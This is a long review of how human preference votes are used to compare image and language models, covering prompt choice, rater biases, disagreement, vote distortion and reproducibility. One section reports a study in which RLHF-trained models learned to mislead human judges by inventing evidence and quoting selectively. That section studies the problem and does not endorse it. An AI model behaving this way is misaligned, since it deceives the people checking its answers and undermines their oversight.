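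Wu and colleagues edited the prompts in HPDv2 to make comparisons between models fairer. Many of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, a database of prompts that people had typed into an image generator. About 15% of prompts there name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% include "artstation", the name of an art website. A model that never saw those words in training may not respond to them, so Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove such style words and rewrite each prompt as a plain sentence. One user's request for the goddess Isis, with two artists' names and several conflicting styles, became a sentence about a regal depiction of Isis. The comparison is fairer as a result, but it no longer tests the models on what people typed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts also neglect logos and graphic design.

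Kirstain and colleagues kept the Pick-a-Pic prompts as users wrote them. They chose 500 test prompts, each from a different user, and removed every training example that used one of them. Using each prompt once matters because some are very common. By Wu and colleagues' count, the 4.7% of distinct prompts that appear more than 50 times account for 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's records. The test users' other prompts can still be in the training data, so a model may have learned from the same people's tastes.

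Papers often train and test on the same source. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains on Pick-a-Pic and uses held-out prompts from the same dataset as one of its tests. This shows whether a method has learned what Pick-a-Pic's users like, but an improvement may not carry over to other requests. In the Diffusion-KTO study, Li and colleagues warn that Pick-a-Pic's prompts lean towards art, and by automatic scores their model did best on painting and concept art. If only one of the methods being compared trained on Pick-a-Pic, the other did not have the same opportunity to learn this taste, so the comparison partly measures the training data. Rafailov and colleagues did test on a new source, news articles, and DPO stayed ahead of PPO.

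### How many prompts give a stable ranking

Even when prompts come from a single set, the random choice of which ones to use can change a ranking. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* tested this with human ratings of four image models on 1,000 COCO captions. The researchers drew 500 random subsets of the captions at each subset size and recalculated each model's average scores for fidelity and match to the caption. For small subsets, the ranges covering the middle 90% of each model's averages overlap heavily, so a study with few prompts could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

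The paper says beside the graph that reaching consistent conclusions about these four models takes more than 100 prompts, but its review of earlier papers cites the same experiment as evidence that a stable ranking takes more than 500. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the graph covers two scores, which may need different numbers of prompts.

On fidelity, the two closest models are 0.37 points apart on the five-point scale. On match to the caption, the closest two are only 0.18 apart, which would take about four times as many prompts to detect. Suppose the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 1.2 points from caption to caption. That figure is an assumption, since the paper does not report it. The closest pair would then swap places this often:

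| Captions | Fidelity (0.37 apart) | Match to caption (0.18 apart) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6% | 23% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 500 | Almost never | 0.04% |

So 100 prompts could be enough to rank the models on fidelity, while ranking them reliably on match could take several hundred. Neither number is a general rule, because these four models differ in basic design, and two methods that fine-tune the same model may produce much closer results.

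The graph may also make large subsets look more reliable than they are. Two random subsets of 500 captions from the same 1,000 share about half their captions, so they tend to give similar results. If the researchers drew captions without repeats, the bands would shrink to nothing at 1,000, even if a new set of 1,000 would rank the models differently.

### Curated prompts or everyday ones

Lee argues that curated prompts produce more consistent preferences, so fewer judgements are needed to find the better model. He compared MT-Bench, which uses curated prompts, with Chatbot Arena, where visitors type whatever they like. For pairs of models that appear in both, he calculated one model's win rate on each prompt and measured how much it varied between prompts. The median variance was 0.102 in Arena and 0.066 in MT-Bench, and for a typical pair it was about 1.5 times higher in Arena.

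The ratio of 1.5 is probably too high. Almost every Arena prompt had only one judgement for a given pair of models. With a single vote, a prompt's win rate is either 0% or 100%, so the variance between prompts depends only on the overall win rate. A model that wins 88.5% of the votes gives a variance of 0.885 × 0.115, or 0.102, even if every prompt favours it equally. MT-Bench had several judgements per prompt, so Lee could separate out the random variation between votes, which was 0.015. Adding it back raises the MT-Bench variance to about 0.081 and reduces the ratio to about 1.3.

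Lee's preference margins do not clearly support this either. He describes them as larger on MT-Bench, but the medians in his table are 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 in Arena. MT-Bench gave clearer results in samples of 50 judgements, where the typical win rate was 6.6 standard errors from 50%, compared with 3.9 in Arena. But the samples came from different sets of model pairs, so the models may explain part of the difference.

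Some prompts are better than others at revealing a difference between models. Raters compared Parti's largest version with a smaller one on how well their images matched the prompt. They found the two about equal on prompts about produce and plants, but clearly preferred the larger one on prompts that asked for written words or an unusual viewpoint. A test made up of prompts like these last two kinds would need fewer judgements to show that the larger model is better.

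It would also exaggerate how much difference most users would notice. Suppose A wins 65% of comparisons on difficult prompts, which make up a fifth of what people ask for, and ties with B on the rest. Its win rate in everyday use would then be 53%. By the formula for statistical power, detecting A's lead takes about 120 judgements on difficult prompts and about 2,900 on everyday ones. The smaller vote is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether A handles difficult prompts better, but a company deciding whether to replace B needs the everyday figure. Lee similarly warns against using margins from a curated test to plan an open-ended one.

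Difficult prompts can also be harder to judge. In the study of four image models, chance-corrected agreement between raters on how well images matched the prompt fell from 0.48 on COCO to 0.19 on DrawBench. The *Imagen 3* team gave up asking raters to check images against prompts of more than 100 words, and instead compared the images with the photographs those prompts described.

Everyday prompts are biased too, since they come from whoever uses a particular website. Kirstain and colleagues argue convincingly that Pick-a-Pic reflects what image-model users want better than COCO does, because COCO's captions describe ordinary photographs. But people who try a free web application for fun may want different pictures than a designer or a teacher would.

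### What one output per prompt leaves out

In most comparisons, raters see one output from each method per prompt. *FOCUS* (2025) fixed the seed at 0, which gave one image per method for each of 150 prompts, so that its 2,000 judgements would provide enough ratings of each image. With enough prompts, one output per method can give a good estimate of the average win rate, but it can't show whether a method lost on a particular prompt by chance or because it nearly always fails there.

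A win rate doesn't show how reliable each method is. Suppose A always produces a good picture, while B produces an excellent one half the time and a useless one the other half. If each comparison uses one picture from each method, both win 50% of the time. A user who generates four pictures with B and keeps the best will get an excellent one 94% of the time, but a user who generates only one will get a useless picture half the time. The first user should choose B and the second should choose A, even though the two methods have the same win rate.

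DrawBench's original procedure avoided this problem by showing raters eight random images from each model at once. Raters answered which set had higher quality and which matched the caption better, or said they had no preference. They could have seen occasional failures, but neither question was about variety.

### Winning pairs with outputs that look alike

Training on preferences can make a model's outputs more alike. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. If a reward model has a slight bias towards glossy, bright images, training pushes the image model towards that look whatever the prompt. Their examples include nearly identical faces for prompts that describe different people.

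A side-by-side vote can miss a lack of variety in a method's outputs because raters never see two outputs from the same method together. A lack of variety can even raise the win rate. For a given prompt and opponent, a model's win rate is an average over all the outputs it might produce, so it is highest when the model always produces the output most likely to win. Producing other outputs as well lowers the win rate unless they are equally likely to win.

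Chen and colleagues tested quality and variety in separate votes. They compared their method, D2-Align, with FLUX, the image model it started from, and with the rival training methods DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO. For the quality vote, they drew 100 prompts at random from HPDv2 and made one image per method for each prompt, using the same seed. Twenty people picked the best of the five images, and D2-Align took 48.2% of the overall choices. As in the SIPO study, this is a share of first places rather than a win rate against one rival, so five equally good methods would each take 20%. All the methods had trained on HPDv2, and Chen and colleagues do not say whether they kept the 100 prompts out of training.

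The variety vote used 80 sets of images from prompts that asked for different faces, art styles, layouts, or lighting and colour. Twenty people chose the method that best showed the requested variety without repeating itself. On lighting and colour, D2-Align received 33.7% of choices, FLUX 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. People therefore chose DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO less often than FLUX, the model both methods started from. Flow-GRPO's faces also varied less than FLUX's on an automatic measure, with an average similarity between the people in its portraits of 0.391, compared with 0.280 for FLUX.

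DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO scored highest on HPS v2.1, the reward model they had trained on, but D2-Align won both human votes. These results are good evidence that an automatic score can rise while variety falls. They do not show that human raters prefer a collapsed model pair by pair, although the arithmetic of win rates means that this could happen.

The variety vote also mixed two faults, failing to follow the prompt and repeating the same composition. An ordinary vote could detect a model that returns a bright picture when asked for dim lighting, as long as the vote included such prompts. Detecting repeated compositions requires several outputs for the same prompt.

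### Choosing prompts well

A random sample of prompts inherits any bias in the set it came from. In the DMPO study, Li and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing their 100 prompts equally from Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and PartiPrompts. That left about 33 from each, too few to show whether the result differed between sets.

Authors can redraw a random sample of prompts until they get a good result, so they should fix the list before generating any outputs. Using every prompt in a public test set fixes the list without extra work, but authors can still choose which test set to report unless they name it in advance.

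Reporting results by category lets readers apply their own weights, which is useful because there is no neutral way to combine categories. PartiPrompts has 46 abstract prompts, about 3% of the total. *FestDPO* sampled equally from each of the 12 categories, which raises the share of abstract prompts to about 8%. With separate win rates, a reader who mostly wants portraits could use the portrait result and ignore the average. However, each category has fewer judgements. The Diffusion-KTO vote had about 25 per style for each opponent, so a win rate for one style would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and only a large reversal between styles would be visible.

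Generating several outputs per prompt reduces the influence of a lucky seed. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), like the Diffusion-KTO study, compared the median automatic scores of five images per prompt. But a median does not show failures or how similar the images are. When raters' time is limited, adding prompts usually makes the average win rate more precise than adding seeds does, because outputs for the same prompt tend to win or lose together. Extra seeds are most useful for testing reliability and variety. For those tests, raters need to see several outputs from each method side by side and answer a separate question about how much each method's outputs differ from one another.

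## What raters reward and how much they disagree

A fair vote on well-chosen prompts can show which outputs raters prefer, but not why. To find out why, researchers change one feature of the outputs at a time, or compare raters' choices with something measured separately, such as whether an answer is correct.

### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank pictures of faces, four at a time. The instructions described every picture as AI-generated, but two in each set of four were real photographs. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

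The main analysis uses only the two photographs in each set, not the AI images. It subtracts the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averages the differences for each participant. If attractiveness had no bearing on the rankings, these averages would scatter around zero. In both groups they tended to be positive (one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for taste). The link was stronger in the group asked about taste (Mann–Whitney test, p = 0.028).

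Only the fidelity result suggests a mistake, because people asked for their preference can reasonably choose an attractive face. Even that result may have other explanations. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so a high rank may have raised the rating. Good lighting could also make both the photograph and the face in it look better.

To see how much this could matter, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, in which the gap between two competitors' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. When the less attractive photographs competed against the more attractive AI images, the AI images finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to a win rate of roughly 67%. When the photographs were the more attractive side, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much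 smaller. They describe these as constructed scenarios. Real image models produce a mixture of faces, so the 124-point gap is an extreme case and not an estimate of the error in any existing leaderboard.

Reward models seem to inherit the bias. The researchers used software to edit 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs. For four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, including PickScore and HPS v2.1, scores correlated more strongly with the "attractive" edit than with any other, at 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. Its raters were told to judge fidelity, match to the prompt and harmlessness, whereas Pick-a-Pic's users clicked the image they personally preferred. This difference may explain the result, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

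The researchers then prompted an image model with "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPS v2.1 score. The score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, but the faces' average attractiveness, as predicted by another model on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose, from 0.15 to 0.87. An author who reported only the HPS scores would report an improvement, even though the pictures matched the prompt less well.

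### Length

Raters often favour longer text, as they did with Stiennon and colleagues' summarisers, and automatic judges tend to do the same. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four automatic judges compared models' summaries, and the longer one won about 74% of decided pairs. Winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. But a longer summary can also contain more of the important information, so this correlation does not show that length itself caused the wins.

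Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, separated the effects of quality and length using judgements from 51 practising lawyers. A language model carried out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which the researchers set by asking for more or less depth, precision and completeness. Lawyers who compared outputs from two levels picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but the better outputs also tended to be longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker output in 300 pairs to reverse which output was longer, and lawyers from the first round judged the new pairs.

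By their estimate, about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better outputs, measured as the distance from 50%, was associated with length. If that share holds for the whole dataset, length accounts for about 11 of the 17 points. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it. The preference for longer outputs may not all be bias, since careful legal work may need more words to cover exceptions.

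The study also gives a reason to use side-by-side comparisons. Lawyers from the same group scored outputs one at a time against checklists written by legal experts. The intended winner scored higher only 54.2% of the time, and the median time was 4.7 minutes per score and 1.9 minutes per comparison. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers recognise some qualities that are hard to list in advance, but acknowledge that comparisons may have been quicker partly because people used length as a shortcut.

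A known length bias can still be hard to correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics questions, whose answers can be padded and still be correct. It found that an older reward model favoured the wordier version, while state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalise it.

### Confident tone and hidden errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how an answer's tone affects raters' judgements. The researchers used hidden instructions to make language models answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. Across all answers, assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, although good answers may sound more assertive anyway.

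Hosking and colleagues also included answers that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but didn't change whether their statements were true. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them, which suggests that a poor general impression affects how people judge accuracy. When studies ask raters about appeal and accuracy separately, as many do, the two ratings may therefore not be fully independent.

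Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human preferences exploits such weaknesses. People had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. They judged answers from before and after PPO training, which used a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. The share of answers they approved rose by 9.4 percentage points after training, but the share that were correct barely rose. On questions that the model got wrong both times, they accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% after it.

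The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance by inventing evidence or quoting selectively. In a second experiment, people had ten minutes to check a program, and training raised their rate of accepting wrong programs by 18.3 percentage points. The models in that experiment were rewarded for passing two simple tests, chosen to imitate how people check code. The models were small by today's standards, and raters with more time might have caught more of the errors. But Wen and colleagues paid raters more for correct verdicts, which gave them a reason to look carefully.

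A more recent study of experts, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), is more reassuring about outright mistakes. It collected 26,804 preferences from clinicians who compared models' answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote them. For about 5,200 of these comparisons, the researchers analysed the same clinician's ratings of both answers. Clinicians rarely preferred an answer they had rated as less accurate (2.1% of comparisons) or more harmful (4.0%).

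More often, the preferred answer was no better than the other. This happened in 39% of comparisons for accuracy and 46% for harmlessness. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety, but when two answers are equally safe, a clinician has to choose on other grounds. The researchers also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call the first three surface features, but a clear and complete answer is useful to a doctor. The stronger point is that a high win rate is weak evidence about how often a model fails. Clinicians judged that the most preferred model failed on harmlessness 18.0% of the time and the second most preferred 7.2%, although the two models answered different mixes of cases.

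### Better questions and better screening

Researchers can reduce some of this noise by wording the questions more precisely. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, crowdworkers rated 200 images, half of them photographs, with two versions of the questions. One version used typical survey labels. The other described each option more precisely and replaced a general question about quality with one about whether the image looked AI-generated or real. The more precise version raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.07 to 0.26 for match to the prompt and from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the gain for fidelity may come from asking a different question, since raters can agree on whether an image looks real and still disagree on whether it is good.

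The researchers then kept the precise questions and varied who could take part. The last column shows how far the photographs' average fidelity score, out of 5, was above that of images from Stable Diffusion:

| Adult workers who could take part | Agreement on fidelity | Agreement on match to prompt | Median time per image | Photographs' lead on fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with many approved tasks | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 seconds | 0.97 |
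| The same, in English-speaking countries | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 seconds | 1.60 |
| The same, after passing a short skills test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 seconds | 1.61 |
| Workers with Amazon's "Masters" status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 seconds | 1.93 |

The photographs' lead was twice as large among the "Masters" as in the least screened group. Researchers who use the least screened group could therefore miss a difference that more careful raters would see. But screening with a skills test left so few eligible workers that collecting the ratings took much longer.

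Higher agreement is not proof of better judgement. Raters who all favoured attractive faces would agree with one another very well.

Even careful raters can be unsure which of two images they prefer. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as each chose the image they preferred in 60 pairs and reported their confidence. On average, a participant had high confidence in 28 choices, medium in 22 and low in 10. The images had no severe defects, so close calls were probably more common than in a typical vote. Participants looked back and forth between the images more often when they had low confidence (0.38 times a second) than when they had high confidence (0.31).

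A win rate counts a confident choice and a guess equally. Researchers could test whether low-confidence choices really are guesses by showing people the same pairs again. The number of glances between the images was only a rough guide to confidence. It separated high-confidence choices from the others with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always picking the more common category.

### When experts and crowdworkers disagree

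Screening raters can change which outputs a panel prefers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed about half the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these.

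With only two people per pool, it is hard to tell how much of this disagreement is due to expertise, because two pairs of crowdworkers would also have named opposite winners sometimes. In a second dataset, a benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of unanimous items. Papers whose authors act as raters may therefore get different results than they would with outside raters.

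Despite these reversals, both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Reversals on single comparisons mostly cancelled out, and so did many of GPT-4's disagreements with the DPO volunteers.

What remains after this cancelling is small, but it can be enough to reverse two close models. Changing the pool shifted each model's win rate by about 1.9 points (the standard deviation). Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap $g$ between them. That difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so if the shifts follow a normal distribution, then

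$$\Pr(\text{swap}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{2.6}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. A gap of 11.1 points, the largest among the six models, is almost certain to survive a change of pool. A gap of 2.5 points has a 17% chance of reversing, and the smallest gap, 0.8 points, had a 38% chance. The identical rankings therefore owed something to luck.

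Adding models makes a change in their order more likely, because there are more gaps between them and the gaps are smaller. Jha estimates that if the models were evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, changing the pool would alter the order 28% of the time with six models, 86% with ten and almost always with twenty. These figures extrapolate from only six models. A paper on preference optimisation may compare four or five methods, but the gaps between them could easily be as small as those on a leaderboard with many models.

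The choice of raters also affects how reliable an automatic judge appears. Three language models used as judges all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Readers therefore need to know who the human raters were when a paper reports that its judge agrees with humans.

### Training and testing on the same bias

A bias that raters share is harder to deal with than disagreement among them, because a model can learn the bias through preference optimisation. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good outputs 60% of the time. A model trained on their choices may learn to write longer outputs. If nothing else about the outputs changes, new raters with the same bias will prefer the trained model to the starting model 60% of the time, and the paper will report that training improved the model.

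Wen and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing three rewards: what developers want, such as a correct answer; the approval of human raters; and the score that training maximises, which usually comes from a model of those raters. Because this score approximates human approval, raising it tends to raise approval too, including where raters approve of the wrong things, so approval can rise without any improvement in correctness.

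When two methods train on the same preference pairs, both can learn the bias, and the one that learns it more thoroughly has an advantage in the vote. That method may well also fit the preference data better in general, so its win could reflect both real improvement and bias. The experiments on faces and on misleading answers, which compare models before and after optimisation, make such a win plausible, but they do not show that any published method won because of a shared bias.

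Authors can check for length bias by comparing only outputs of similar length, or by measuring accuracy independently of the raters. Matching for length may hide a real improvement, as the example of legal work suggests. Measuring accuracy avoids this problem but takes more time.

### Mild majorities and strong minorities

A defender of human votes could reply that preference is the stated target of these methods, so if people like longer answers and attractive faces, a model that provides them has succeeded.

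This is a good reply for matters of taste, but it fails when raters are wrong by their own standards. The raters in the study by Wen and colleagues were trying to identify correct answers, and would presumably want to know if they had accepted invented evidence. In the face study, the reply applies to the participants who ranked by taste, but not to those asked about fidelity.

Even for taste, the share of votes can be a poor measure of how satisfied people are. Imagine that 60% of users mildly prefer method A and 40% strongly prefer method B, with these values on a scale from 0 to 1:

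| Group | Value of A's outputs | Value of B's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of users | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average over all users | 0.40 | 0.66 |

If everyone votes for the output they value more, A wins 60% of the votes, although B gives users much more on average.

Real votes are less predictable than that. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that a user who values the two outputs at $u_A$ and $u_B$ chooses A with probability $\sigma(k(u_A-u_B))$. Here $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss, and a larger $k$ means that votes follow people's values more closely. With $k=5$, users in the first group choose A only 62% of the time, while those in the second choose B 98% of the time, so B wins with 62% of all votes. At about $k=16$ the methods tie, and at $k=50$ A wins with 60%. The vote can therefore reflect how strong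 preferences are, because people with a mild preference vote less consistently. Whether it picks the method with the higher average depends on how inconsistently people vote.

This helps only up to a point, since a very strong preference still produces just one vote. Suppose that 20% of users value A's outputs at 1 and B's at 0, while the other 80% value A's at 0 and B's at 0.1. With $k=5$, the vote is almost exactly tied, although A's average value is 0.20 and B's is 0.08.

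Gölz and colleagues call the worst-case loss of this kind distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of what the method chooses. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no rule for counting the votes can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

For $k=5$ this is about 2.5, as in the example with the 20% minority. Collecting more votes does not remove the problem, because very different populations can produce the same win rates. The bound describes the worst case and does not show that typical losses are this large. Gölz and colleagues also prove that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback can do worse than the bound, because both fit a single quality score to people who want different things.

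The argument depends on comparing how much different people value something. Someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless could still defend the majority's choice. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an output would help, but people use rating scales differently. For example, one participant in the eye-tracking study reported high confidence in 59 of 60 choices. Instead of adding such ratings together, papers could report how many raters strongly preferred each method, alongside the win rate.

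## Whether the result survives new raters and new training runs

A side-by-side comparison records how one group of raters judged outputs from one checkpoint per method. Researchers can check the result by showing the same outputs to new raters, or by training new models with both methods and comparing those checkpoints. A result that holds with new raters can still fail to hold with newly trained models.

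### Rerunning published votes

ReproHum, a research project on human evaluations of language systems, set out to have partner laboratories rerun published experiments. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard this was. The project started with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and removed those that reported no new human evaluation, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than $2,000 to repeat. Of the remaining 116, fewer than 5% gave enough public information for a rerun, and 59 did not make clear how many people had taken part.

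The team then wrote to the authors, but only 39% replied. Many of those could not help, most often because they had left a student post and nobody had kept the files. The team ended up with complete details for experiments from 15 papers, or 13%.

One project chose six human evaluation experiments in NLP to repeat and found flaws in five. These included wrong figures that made systems look better or worse than they were, a failed attempt to shuffle the items, and attention checks that only some participants had to pass. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, by Thomson, Reiter and Belz, later reported flaws in every experiment the project selected. One kind of flaw was loading the wrong system's outputs for raters to judge, which would make a side-by-side comparison worthless.

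These experiments mostly predate preference optimisation, so the percentages may not carry over to it. The 5% is also imprecise. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) checked a random sample of 20 papers and found one that supplied both the outputs and the form raters used, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 25%.

When laboratories managed to rerun an evaluation, the systems usually kept their order. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) list 22 reruns by partner laboratories. Across these reruns, 116 of 154 pairwise results (75%) matched the original. Guessing which system in each pair did better would match about half the time.

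One of the repeated experiments closely resembles a preference vote. Raters saw text from DExperts, a 2021 method for steering what a language model writes, beside text from one of four rivals. They chose the more fluent text or called a tie. These are DExperts' win rates with ties left out, and the share of ties in brackets:

| Opponent | Original vote | First rerun | Second rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
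| GPT-2 | 50% (40%) | 51% (23%) | 51% (32%) |
| DAPT | 43% (39%) | 51% (19%) | 42% (29%) |
| PPLM | 54% (33%) | 59% (19%) | 54% (28%) |
| GeDi | 56% (35%) | 56% (20%) | 51% (29%) |

Belz and Thomson rate the reproducibility of these results as medium to poor, and count only two of the four findings as upheld in each rerun. Their count treats ties as verdicts alongside wins and losses, and the new raters called far fewer ties. With ties left out, most of the win rates moved by five points or less. The largest change, about nine points in the comparison against DAPT, turned a loss into a narrow win.

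Belz and colleagues pooled three years of reruns of human evaluations and found that scores tended to shift less when the experiment had more raters, offered few possible answers, or asked for a comparison instead of a separate rating for each output. On average, scores varied by about 16% of their mean in comparisons and 23% in separate ratings. This mildly supports side-by-side votes, but the data came from only 26 sets of evaluations, which differed in many other ways.

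### Two reruns of the same ranking

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020) tested two models that explain why a political claim is true or false. One had learned to write explanations and to predict the verdict together, while the other had learned to explain separately. Three colleagues of the researchers ranked both models' explanations and a human-written one for 40 claims. They ranked by "coverage", which meant including the important points and missing none. Two laboratories later gave the same explanations to three doctoral students each. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

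| Panel | Human-written | Joint training | Separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| First rerun | 1.58 | 1.83 | 2.03 |
| Second rerun | 2.18 | 1.62 | 1.93 |

The first rerun (Loakman and Lin, 2024, *ReproHum #0087-01*) supports the original ranking. In the second, which Gao, Ruan and Wan (2024) reported under the same number, the human-written explanations fell from first place to last.

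One claim was that the investor Warren Buffett had called a businessman's scheme "financial weapons of mass destruction". The human-written explanation points out that Buffett was criticising a whole class of investments, not this businessman. All three original raters ranked that explanation first. All three raters in the second rerun ranked it last, preferring a model's explanation that repeats the claim and hardly addresses whether it is true.

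Gao and colleagues suspect that the two panels understood "coverage" differently. The original raters seem to have checked whether the explanation supports the verdict, while the new raters checked whether it mentions everything in the claim. The first reading makes more sense for fact-checking, but the instructions contained no worked example of good coverage to rule out the second.

The two laboratories also calculated different levels of rater agreement from the original data. The 2020 paper reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.26. Using the raw rankings, Loakman and Lin calculated 0.27, while Gao and colleagues calculated 0.12.

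### A rerun that cut a success rate by more than half

The second case shows how far a change of raters can move a percentage, although its raters gave separate verdicts instead of comparing outputs side by side. A 2022 system flags phrases that a machine translation has left out or added. In the original study, two linguists confirmed 36.3% of the flagged omissions. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (Plátek, Lango and Dušek, 2023) repeated the experiment with two German-speaking students, who confirmed 14.2%.

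The new result lies far outside the original study's 95% interval of 32.6% to 40.2%, which did not allow for a change of raters.

The detailed answers show where the standards differed. Raters could mark a translation as wrong because it left out something important, or because it left out something trivial or easy to infer. The two panels each judged about 610 flagged omissions:

| Raters' verdict | Original | Rerun |
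|---|---|---|
| Wrong: important information missing | 114 | 80 |
| Wrong: only trivial information missing | 107 | 7 |
| Correct, though trivial information is missing | 25 | 103 |

About three quarters of the fall comes from the second row. The students saw many of the same trivial gaps but did not count them as errors. If only important omissions count, the success rate falls much less, from 18.7% to 13.1%. The study's main conclusion also held, since both panels confirmed more omissions than additions.

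Plátek and colleagues could not have finished without help from the original researchers. Software updates had broken the rating interface, but the researchers happened to have kept a working copy. The published analysis script also had a bug. When a sentence contained several flagged phrases, the script kept only the last verdict, and it had lost 54 of the original verdicts this way. Correcting this hardly changed the results.

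### What datasheets ask researchers to record

Concern about reproducibility has become more common in research on evaluating language systems. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers in this area and found concern about reproducibility in 1.7% of those published up to 2021 and 15.0% of those from 2022 to 2024. They also examined the checklists that authors complete when submitting to ACL and NeurIPS, two major research conferences. Both cover the instructions and pay given to human participants, but neither covers whether the sample was large enough or whether the design of a comparison justifies the claim that one model is better.

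The Human Evaluation Datasheet, which the ReproHum laboratories fill in for every rerun, covers the design of a vote in more detail. SCOOTER is a framework for online studies of whether people notice that an image has been altered. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, built it around ten known problems with online participants, and much of it would suit a preference vote. The table pairs some of the items with the failures they could expose or prevent:

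| What to record | Asked for by | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters and of items | Datasheet | Nobody can rerun the vote or judge its precision |
| Permitted answers, and whether raters compare outputs or score them singly | Datasheet | A rerun changes the task, for instance by removing ties |
| Whether raters judge correctness or general quality, and against what | Datasheet | Papers use one name for different qualities |
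| Everyone recruited, including those excluded | SCOOTER | Researchers drop inconvenient raters unnoticed |
| Pay, and time spent per image | SCOOTER | Raters rush or lose interest |
| The largest difference that counts as negligible | SCOOTER | "No significant difference" passes for equality |

SCOOTER also sets its exclusion rules in advance. Participants take a colour-vision test and a comprehension test, then complete six attention checks placed among the images. Failing two of these checks disqualifies them. In the first experiment, 74 of 128 people remained. With that many exclusions and no fixed rule, researchers could easily influence the result by choosing whom to remove.

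A datasheet would not have prevented the dispute over coverage. Belz and Thomson classify that experiment as a judgement of quality, based on content and relative to the input, which fits both readings. A pilot in which a few raters explain their choices would be more likely to reveal the confusion. Belz and colleagues suggest having an outsider fill in the datasheet, because authors often believe they have explained something that others still find ambiguous.

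### One checkpoint is not a method

All nine raters in the three fact-checking panels gave the jointly trained model a better average rank than the separately trained one. If the two models' explanations were equally good, nine independent raters would all favour the same model only once in 256 times. But all nine judged the same outputs from the same two models, so their rankings cannot show whether joint training would still win if someone trained both models again.

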